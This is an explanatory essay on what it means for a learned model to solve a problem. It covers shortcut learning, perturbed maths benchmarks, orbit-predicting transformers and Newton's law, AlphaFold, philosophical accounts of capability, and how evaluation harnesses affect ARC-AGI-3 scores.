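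The experiments used one-layer networks, each trained on 8,192 sequences and tested on 1,024 with the first trigger moved. Accuracy tended to rise as the range of filler lengths widened. These networks were unusually simple. Each had only two tables of parameters, each table was trained in a single large step, and the input already included the symbol before each position. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but the change from one method to the other was more gradual.

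Kawata and colleagues got networks to learn the general method by widening the training data, while Ye and colleagues did so by narrowing it. In both cases, the change made the shortcut less useful for reducing the training error. Greater variety does not always help, since adding many graphs with very long paths would make the connectivity examples more varied but the resulting network worse.

### A rule missing from the examples

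Failures like these have led some critics to argue that transformers can only interpolate, that is, predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) set up a task in which interpolation gives the wrong answer. A row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by leaving the network's prediction out of the training score wherever that pattern occurred.

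Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, for which the correct next value is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that copies the most similar example predicts the wrong value. A vote among all seven visible patterns also gives 0, by four to three. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity always fail on the hidden pattern in this way.

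The transformer had another source of evidence because it had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next step. A wrong value for the hidden pattern at one step causes errors in nearby cells at the next, and training did penalise those errors. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 networks had recovered the missing value. Gray then used 220 passes for the patterns on which the networks had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

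A separate calculation showed that the additional steps are essential, because one step never determines the hidden value and two always do. In a related test with a larger neighbourhood, Gray hid 8 of 32 patterns. All ten networks succeeded when they could learn through several steps, and none succeeded when they predicted only one.

One clear success is enough to refute the claim that transformers can, in principle, only interpolate. But the experiment doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the data implied the missing value without showing it directly.

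Gray's second experiment is closer to what language models do, because the network had to write out its working. It received numbers produced by two operations in a row and had to identify the operations and apply them to a new number. The seven operations made 49 ordered pairs. Gray left one pair out of training at a time, then tested the network on that pair, whose operations it had trained on only in other combinations. On four pairs that he studied closely, average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 per cent.

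None of this shows how often transformers learn such rules in ordinary use, and Gray says that his results do not establish that any particular large language model does so. His results are also compatible with the connectivity results, because a network that could learn a general method may still learn a shortcut that does well enough in training.

### Large language models on altered tasks

Researchers usually don't know which methods a large language model might have learned or exactly what its training data contained, so they often alter a familiar task and see how much the score falls. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including addition in base nine. In base nine, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three units. A person can adjust to this if they understand carrying, but not if they have only memorised ordinary sums.

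GPT-4 and three other models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. They acknowledged that this inference holds only if the two versions are about equally hard. They also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base nine, to check that the models had understood the instructions.

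In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 difficult problems from American school mathematics competitions. Each problem has a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that needs a different method, though the wording changes little. In one original, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people present in a random order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36.

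All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard variants. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, fell from 94.3 per cent on the originals to 78.5. The researchers were concerned that models apply familiar techniques without checking that they still fit. They examined 20 errors and estimated that such mistakes made up 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But they had designed the hard variants to require more advanced skills, so even a model that always chose its method carefully would be expected to do somewhat worse.

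*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a larger fall in scores. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent on problems whose rules contradicted familiar facts, and one with 3 billion dropped from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent on the same kind of problem. The paper interprets this as the models reciting memorised knowledge, and supports that with an example of a model's written reasoning.

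Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *SHAPE of Thinking* by examining the solutions as well as the scores. They used 115 of Huang and colleagues' problems and had another language model sort each step of the written solutions into eleven families of mathematical moves, such as splitting into cases or working backwards. They then compared how often each family appeared in solutions to the original problem and its variants. In the last two columns of the table, 0 means the same mix of moves as in the original and 1 means no overlap.

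| Model | Original (% correct) | Simple (% correct) | Hard (% correct) | Change in moves, simple | Change in moves, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 71.0 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 97.0 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7 | 58.3 | 31.3 | 0.152 | 0.253 |
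| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 69.6 | 40.9 | 0.197 | 0.231 |

Every model did worse on the hard variants than on the simple ones, but its mix of moves also changed more on the hard variants. For Qwen3-8B, this difference was visible within the first five steps. If the models had simply repeated their old solutions, the mix should have stayed much the same. Song and colleagues therefore warn that lower accuracy alone does not show that a model kept using the same techniques, though they accept that the model may still misapply some of them.

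Song and colleagues' evidence also has limits. A solution can contain a different mix of moves and still depend on one technique that no longer fits. The families are broad, and the model that labelled the steps agreed with human judges well but not perfectly. As Song and colleagues point out, written reasoning may not reflect the calculations that produced the answer. The models tested are fairly small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do.

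A particular wrong answer can be better evidence of a system's method than a lower score is. In the round-table problem, the original method gives the wrong answer 1/12, much as the edge-counting shortcut wrongly labels two separate cliques as connected. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the hard variant 20 times. It was right 10 times, and in 3 of the 10 wrong attempts it reduced the new problem to the old one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can use a suitable method on one attempt and an unsuitable one on the next.

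## Correct predictions without the law behind them

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates compares two guides to Larissa. One knows the road, while the other has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which way to go. Socrates points out that either will get a traveller there safely. Meno suggests that the guide with knowledge will always succeed and the other only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always correct will always succeed too.

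Socrates still thinks knowledge is worth more than correct opinion. He compares correct opinions to the legendary statues of Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. People easily lose a correct opinion, he says, until they tie it down by working out why it is true.

The connectivity networks that relied on a shortcut gave wrong answers on some graphs, so they had not solved the whole problem. It is less clear whether a learned method that is right on every case must also capture why its answers are right to have solved the problem. Planetary orbits are a good example to examine because physicists know the law behind them.

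### A network trained on orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with his law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learns only to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

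Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each record. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so that positions would resemble words.

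The network accurately predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that assumes the planet hasn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of a planet and its star depends only on their state, which consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this theory should prefer rules that depend on the state.

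To test this, they made up 100 quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and calculated each one for 100 examples. They then fine-tuned 100 copies of the trained network, which means they trained each copy further, on one of the quantities. Every copy made predictions for the same new inputs. If the copies relied on the state, two inputs with similar states would get similar predictions from copy after copy, and two with very different states usually would not. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly.

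The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had no strong bias towards Newtonian mechanics.

The researchers also tested the network's predictions of the force directly. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five searches gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers searched the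 oracle's predictions in the same way, they found Newton's law every time.

The paper interprets this as the network applying a different law depending on the task. The evidence for that is weak, because all five searches used the same fine-tuned network and the same task. They differed only in which 1,000 points the researchers drew at random from one test set. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so each search found a formula that happened to fit its sample. Either way, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

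A network cannot work out the force on a planet from its path alone, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass and the path hardly depends on that mass. The larger test allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning. Since the masses stay the same, anyone who knows the law can use one value to work out the force anywhere else on the orbit. If the force is 8 units at distance 1, it must be 2 units at distance 2. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The search again returned a wrong formula, in which the force falls exponentially with distance.

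### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can erase what a network has learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of numbers inside the network. On systems outside the range of the training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force much easier to estimate with a linear readout.

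They suggest that the damage occurred because the star had the same mass in every fine-tuning example, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance while fitting this narrow set.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, where the original networks were poor at predicting what happened next, the linear readout's estimates of total energy were off by 140 per cent on average. A fully fine-tuned network's were off by only 18 per cent, apparently because it had learned the task during the test.

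This is good evidence that the probe can miss information a network contains, but weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. The readout's force estimates were off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula that fitted them had a 1/*r*² term plus a remainder that also depended on distance and mass. A readout also does not show that the network uses the force to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues had given this as a reason not to rely on readouts, since many different quantities may be readable from the same network.

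Internò and colleagues test what information the network contains, while Vafa and colleagues test whether what it learned helps with a new task. The second test matters to someone who wants to adapt the network, because useful information in the network doesn't help them if fine-tuning erases it.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the bins used to represent positions. A network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained still had a poor internal map of the bins. When Liu and colleagues used that map to reconstruct a circular orbit, they got four blurred clouds of points.

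They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates of a single planet orbiting a fixed star, given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to tolerate their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions the networks could use.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

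Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and Δ*t* is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987), and it is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987) in the next step. The star's pull reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

With a longer record, a network can use Kepler's method instead, by finding the ellipse that fits the past positions and continuing along it. Liu and colleagues used linear readouts to look for both methods. The table gives the quality of the best readouts, where 1 is perfect.

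| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

In this experiment, the networks with the longer record predicted more accurately than those with the shorter record, which seemed closer to Newton's law. Liu and colleagues think the longer record helped because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

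A single planet orbiting a fixed star follows an exact ellipse, so Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse is not a shortcut in that case. Vafa and colleagues calculated their training paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Training on such paths does not favor Newton's method over Kepler's. Kepler's method fails once a second large planet pulls the first one off its ellipse, so it is an adaptation if the problem covers all planetary systems. Liu and colleagues expect a network that uses Newton's method to do better on cases unlike its training examples, but they present this as speculation.

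Sometimes the data cannot determine the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's law of gravity with one in which the pull grows in proportion to distance, as with a spring. If the two pulls are equal at distance 1, an object circling at that distance moves identically under both laws, so even an endless, perfect recording of its orbit could not show which one is true. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be a quarter of the acceleration at distance 1 under Newton's law and twice that acceleration under the other.

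The orbits in Vafa and colleagues' experiment were not ambiguous in this way, because a planet on an ellipse passes through a range of distances. But a network trained only on circular orbits of one size could predict all such orbits perfectly, even though no learning method could extract the law from those examples.

Physical knowledge can still improve predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks that predict orbits to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next position. This made long forecasts more accurate, even though the networks no longer used the extra output when forecasting. But the researchers found that better estimates of a physical quantity don't automatically lead to better long-run forecasts.

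### Three problems about proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 took part in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. John Moult, one of the contest's founders, said that "in some sense the problem is solved".

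It matters which problem he meant. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) had divided the subject into three questions: how to predict the final structure from the sequence of amino acids, which balance of forces makes that structure the stable one, and how the chain gets there so quickly.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure but doesn't describe how the chain folds into it. A calculation by Cyrus Levinthal in the 1960s showed that the chain can't get there by trying every possible shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ of them per second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so they must follow some route that avoids most of the possibilities.

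Unlike a folding protein, AlphaFold can also draw on the sequences of related proteins, often from other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one is often matched by a change in the other, because otherwise the protein might stop working. The program can use these paired changes to infer which parts of the chain are close together without calculating any forces. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available.

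Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, give two further reasons for caution. One is that the known structures already included nearly all the basic shapes that single sections of a protein take, so few test cases were truly unlike the training examples. The other is that AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts the shape of one chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, while leaving out haem, an iron-containing molecule. In nature, the chain never has this shape without haem.

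AlphaFold may nevertheless have learned something about the forces that fold proteins. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022), Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it candidate structures without any related sequences, and its confidence scores ranked them very well. They argue that it has learned an approximate energy function, which scores how stable a structure is, and that it needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. But ranking structures well does not explain which forces make one of them stable.

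Newer programs also predict where small molecules attach to a protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of them, including AlphaFold 3, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. In one test, they took an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The programs mostly still put ATP where it had been, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

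Two atoms cannot occupy the same space, so nobody had to make the altered enzyme to see that a prediction with overlapping atoms is wrong. The programs have to place the molecule somewhere because they cannot indicate that it doesn't attach. But a program that had learned the relevant physics would be less likely to choose the old position. The result suggests that these programs partly rely on memorized positions of ATP in similar proteins, which works well for natural proteins but is risky for someone designing new ones.

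AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem for biologists who need the shape of an ordinary protein, although its predictions are not guaranteed to be correct and some proteins have more than one shape. It did not solve the other two problems. People who say that it "solved protein folding" and people who deny it may therefore disagree only about which problem they mean.

### A table with every answer

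In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is an extreme case of giving correct answers without understanding. The machine has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different texts in that time, so programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with its next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it could talk sensibly with any judge.

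Nobody could build this machine. An hour of typing at 100 keystrokes a minute is 6,000 keystrokes. If each keystroke of sensible English carries about one bit of information, as Claude Shannon estimated, there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ sensible texts of that length, or more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰. Block replied that his point was about what intelligence is, which does not depend on what people can build.

If answers alone decide whether a method solves a problem, a complete and correct table is an exact solution. Game researchers already accept the strong solution of awari, which is essentially a huge table, without asking whether it involves any understanding of the game. Someone still has to show that the entries are right, and because there are so many, this means trusting the program that filled them in.

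If the method matters too, one could say that that program solved awari when it worked out the entries, and that looking them up only reports the results. This is close to Block's view that any intelligence in his machine belongs to its programmers. But his argument is about intelligence, so one can consistently say that the awari table has no intelligence and that a player who uses it has a solution to awari.

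A lookup table is also a poor description of what learned systems do. The orbit network has fewer than one parameter for every 180 items of training data, and it makes predictions for solar systems that were not in that data. It must have learned regularities that many orbits share, whether or not they amount to a law.

A finite table cannot solve a problem with infinitely many instances. A table of greatest common divisors for all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, but it does not cover pairs that include 1,001, which Euclid's algorithm can handle. This difference does not depend on understanding, because a computer can run Euclid's algorithm without understanding why it works.

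### Whether understanding is part of solving

There are good reasons to treat understanding as part of solving a problem. A pupil who copies the answer to a sum has not solved it in the sense that matters to a teacher. Scientists, too, often want to know why something happens, and they can't learn why planets move in ellipses from a table of planetary positions, however accurate.

In both examples, however, solving the problem takes more than a correct answer. The teacher wants the pupil to be able to do other sums, and the scientist has asked for an explanation. If the problem is only to find the planet's position next week, a correct method for finding it solves the problem completely. If a solution also had to be understood, an exact solution could stop counting as a solution when the last person who understood it died.

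A person who relies on a method may need some assurance that it works, but can get it without understanding the method. Buijsman and Durán describe a view on which people may believe a computer model's results if tests, its past record and expert knowledge indicate that it is reliable. Other philosophers also require the model to have a basis in established theory. Mathematicians face a similar choice with machine-checked proofs that apparently nobody understands yet, such as that of the Unique Games Conjecture.

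Understanding is most valuable when conditions change. Buijsman and Durán discuss a network that replaced part of a climate model and became inaccurate when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, because its training had not included such temperatures. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes the errors to the network's failure to represent the physical processes involved. A scientist who understands those processes can at least see that a warmer sea is a new situation, and may be able to calculate what will happen. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes a description of understanding as having compressed models of the world that capture causes and can yield predictions. A researcher quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an article on the orbit study, says that a system would need such a model "to adapt to any possible task".

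Vafa and colleagues tried to measure this benefit using Othello. They trained networks of five types to predict legal moves, then fine-tuned them on new questions, such as which player has more discs on the board. They also scored each network on whether it treated identical boards alike and distinguished different ones. They report that networks with better scores did better on the new questions, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 for accuracy, but they omit the signs of these correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but negative, so networks with a higher combined score did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences this result, so it is little evidence that understanding is harmful, but it doesn't support the paper's claim either. In the same data, every network did better on the new questions if it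 had first learned to predict moves.

Understanding can also exist without a solution. Physicists knew the basic forces between atoms long before 2020, but they could not reliably calculate a protein's shape from them. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes without explaining them. Since people can have either understanding or a solution without the other, it is clearer to treat understanding as a separate good, except where the problem is to find an explanation.

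Even a known law can depend on unstated conditions. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law of gravity predicts. Nineteenth-century astronomers looked for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the difference with general relativity, in which Newton's law is an approximation that works best where gravity is weak.

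## The argument that learned methods do not solve problems

Newton's law is slightly wrong about Mercury, but few people would say that Newton had therefore failed to solve the problem of planetary motion. People say such things more readily about learned methods. The argument behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To solve a problem is to have a method that gives a correct answer on every instance the problem covers.
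2. A learned method gives correct answers only under conditions that the problem statement leaves out.
3. Those conditions can fail.
4. Therefore a learned method does not solve the problem.

A clock that treats every fourth year as a leap year is a good test of the reasoning, although its rule was programmed rather than learned. The clock has not solved the problem of finding leap years, because the problem covers all years and the rule will first fail in 2100.

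The conclusion follows only if "can fail" means that the problem includes an instance where the condition fails and the method gives a wrong answer. For example, the rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year fails in 2100, but that doesn't matter to someone who only needs the leap years from 1901 to 2000.

The claim about learned methods is also too broad. "Learned" describes where a method came from, and a method can be exactly right whatever its origin. For example, a learned rule for recognising mammals from ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs. A tester could try them all, and if the rule were right every time, it would be an exact solution.

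The argument can therefore apply only to learned methods that nobody has shown to be right on every instance. These include nearly all large neural networks. The claim is plausible for them, given the no-free-lunch theorems and the shortcuts that researchers have found in networks with nearly perfect test scores.

### Strict, graded and pragmatic positions

The whole argument is a strict position, though a normal one in a few fields. Researchers who solve board games follow Allis's definitions, under which a program that wins every match it plays may still not have solved the game. But they work on problems with precisely defined instances, and few writers, if any, defend the argument as applied to learned methods in general.

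Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, came fairly close to this argument in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which discusses a model that OpenAI had just announced. He called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but wrote that the key question was how robust its abilities were, which nobody yet knew. He also regretted that so little was known about how it works, because this made him less confident about what it can and can't do. Marcus was asking which conditions the model depends on, and he did not claim that it had solved nothing.

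On a graded view, a method solves more of a problem as it gets more instances right or as its worst error shrinks. "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" makes a graded claim when it calls the game "essentially weakly solved" and reports the remaining error of its program, Cepheus. Valiant's theory of learning also fits this view, because it lets users choose how much error to allow.

On a pragmatic view, a method solves a problem if it works well enough for the purpose that led someone to pose the problem. Herbert Simon applied the same idea to choice and called it satisficing. John Moult's remark that AlphaFold 2 had solved the protein problem "in some sense" is probably best read this way, since biologists could use many of its predictions much as they used measured structures.

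The graded and pragmatic views can lead to different conclusions about the same system. On the graded view, a filter that sorts 95 per cent of mail correctly is 95 per cent of the way to solving the problem, whoever uses it. On the pragmatic view, it may solve the problem for a private inbox but not for a hospital, where misplacing one message in twenty could be dangerous.

### Reliable success in ordinary speech and engineering

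Most people use "solve" less strictly than the argument requires. If a new boiler keeps a house warm for fifteen winters, the family will say it solved the problem of cold bedrooms, even though it would stop in a power cut. They mean it works reliably in the circumstances they expect.

Engineering practice is compatible with the demand for success on every instance, as long as the permitted failures are part of the problem. No bridge can hold every load, but engineers usually work to a written requirement, for example that a bridge must carry lorries of up to 40 tonnes in winds of up to a stated speed. A bridge either meets this requirement in all the cases it covers or does not. Even "no more than one failure in 10,000 uses" is a requirement that a product can meet exactly. The family with the boiler is a better counterexample to the demand because they never wrote down a requirement.

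The family's claim is close to saying that the boiler *can* heat the house, and philosophers have studied such claims in detail. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ask what makes it true that a model can do something, such as add two numbers.

Harding and Sharadin's main example is Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries. A single answer doesn't show whether he has this ability, because he may have guessed right or misjudged a vase in poor light. In their view, getting a wide range of vases right under some conditions isn't enough either, because he may be right by coincidence. He may have seen all these vases before and memorised which were forgeries, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forged ones. Harding and Sharadin think that people in machine learning generally do treat this kind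 of success as enough.

### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tries". They say a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, and they do not assume that the model has intentions. There must be some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the questions, under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries.

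They also propose a practical test. A model's output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. The answer should change if the user changes 23 to 24, but not if the user replaces the plus sign with the word "plus".

Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question. The model again gives the correct sum, but it would also answer 57 if asked to add 24 and 34, so this output is not an attempt at addition. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, a change in wording alone could have changed the answer.

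The test would also detect the shortcut in the networks trained to find connected points in a graph. Adding one edge between two separate cliques of ten points each changes the correct answer for 100 pairs of points, because every point in one clique becomes connected to every point in the other. A network that multiplies edge counts classifies these pairs as connected both before and after the edge is added. By Harding and Sharadin's test, its output for the separate cliques is not an attempt to find connections.

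To evaluate a model, they would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard any outputs that don't attempt an answer, and calculate the success rate on the rest. The model has the capability if this rate is high under at least one set.

This procedure can give a high success rate to a network that is often wrong. Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions, 400 of its outputs fail the test for trying, and 590 of the other 600 are correct. The success rate is then 98 per cent, but as many as 410 of the 1,000 answers could be wrong. Harding and Sharadin partly allow for this. They are wary of crediting a model with a capability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they suggest that evaluators report how often it tries. Still, a model can have a capability in their sense without solving the problem for someone who depends on all its answers.

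Their account also allows an ability to rest on a rule of thumb. If Kevin had a simple rule that worked on every vase, they think it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries by using it. If he worked for an auctioneer who only ever showed him vases he had memorised, he would have the ability in that job, though not in general. By the same reasoning, a spam filter can have an ability specific to the mail it receives.

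### Success across possible situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, rejects two older accounts of what people can do. In debates about free will, philosophers often say that someone can do a thing if they would do it when properly motivated. In logic and linguistics, the usual account is that someone can do a thing if doing it is possible given certain facts. Jaster proposes instead that to have an ability is to succeed in a sufficient proportion of possible situations.

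Jaster's proposal explains why the mere possibility of success is not enough for an ability. A program that guesses at random could happen to factor any number, but it would fail in almost all possible runs. Her account also allows abilities to come in degrees and standards to vary with context. It covers things agents do without intending to, such as digesting food, but it is still an account of agents, so applying it to computer programs means extending it.

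The account needs a way to decide which situations to include. Jaster observes that some people can do a handstand but very few can do it drunk. If a gymnast nearly always succeeds when sober and nearly always fails when drunk, her success rate depends on how many drunken situations the account includes. The situations in which she actually attempts handstands are an obvious choice, but someone who wants to know whether she could do one after drinking at a wedding might choose differently.

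### The generality problem

A similar difficulty arises in the theory of knowledge, where philosophers call it the generality problem. In the 1970s Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly leads to true beliefs. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in 1998 that any particular process belongs to many types. Someone who recognises a maple tree through a window on a sunny afternoon is using eyesight, using eyesight in good light, and identifying a tree by its leaves. These types can have different success rates, and Goldman's proposal leaves open which one determines whether the belief is justified.

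The program that always gives 1 as the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers has the same problem. The table shows how often it is right on random pairs from a very large range, depending on which pairs are included.

| Pairs included | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 61 |
| Pairs with at least one odd number | 81 |
| Pairs of consecutive numbers | 100 |
| Pairs of even numbers | 0 |

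The program correctly gives 1 as the greatest common divisor of 8 and 9. That pair belongs to three of these groups, so one could call the program's method for it 61, 81 or 100 per cent reliable.

A method's expected success rate also depends on how the method is described. When researchers trained 100 small networks to sort lists, 26 learned a method that also worked almost perfectly on much longer lists. The expected success rate on long lists is therefore about a quarter if the method is described as "training a network of this kind", but nearly 100% if it is described as "using one of those 26 networks".

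A problem statement specifies which instances count but usually not how often each will occur, so it removes only some of the uncertainty about a method's success rate. The strict position, which requires a method to be right on every instance, has an advantage here, because such a method has a success rate of 100 per cent however the instances are grouped or weighted. Applying the strict position still requires deciding what belongs to the method.

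### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, a change in the setup around GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Marcus discussed, raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released that March. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal as they play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model tested at the time scored below 1 per cent.

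The score is a measure of efficiency. For each level, the system gets

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A system that takes 100 actions where this person took 10 therefore scores 1 per cent on that level. A system could finish every level and still score only about 63 per cent, if it always took 26 per cent more actions than the human.

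A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness describes the state of the game to the model, carries out its moves, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. The run cost $26,000. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, the score was 99.9 per cent. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, this harness preserves the state of the model's reasoning.

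Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness. The harness clearly made the difference between the two scores, but it could not have played the games without the model. Some people can multiply two six-digit numbers with pencil and paper but not in their heads. It would be strange to say that the paper did the multiplication, or to ignore the paper when comparing them with people who had none.

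Harding and Sharadin treat a harness as one of the background conditions, and hold that a model has a capability if it succeeds with one suitable harness. But they also suggest that any part of the set-up that is the same in every evaluation can sensibly be counted as part of the model, and that a very complex set-up may amount to a new model. They regard the choice of what to count as part of the model as largely a matter of convention.

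Some conventions are still better than others, because a harness can contain knowledge of the test. In an experiment with Duke University, a hand-designed harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1 per cent on a game its designers knew, but the model scored zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the success on the first game evidently came from the designers.

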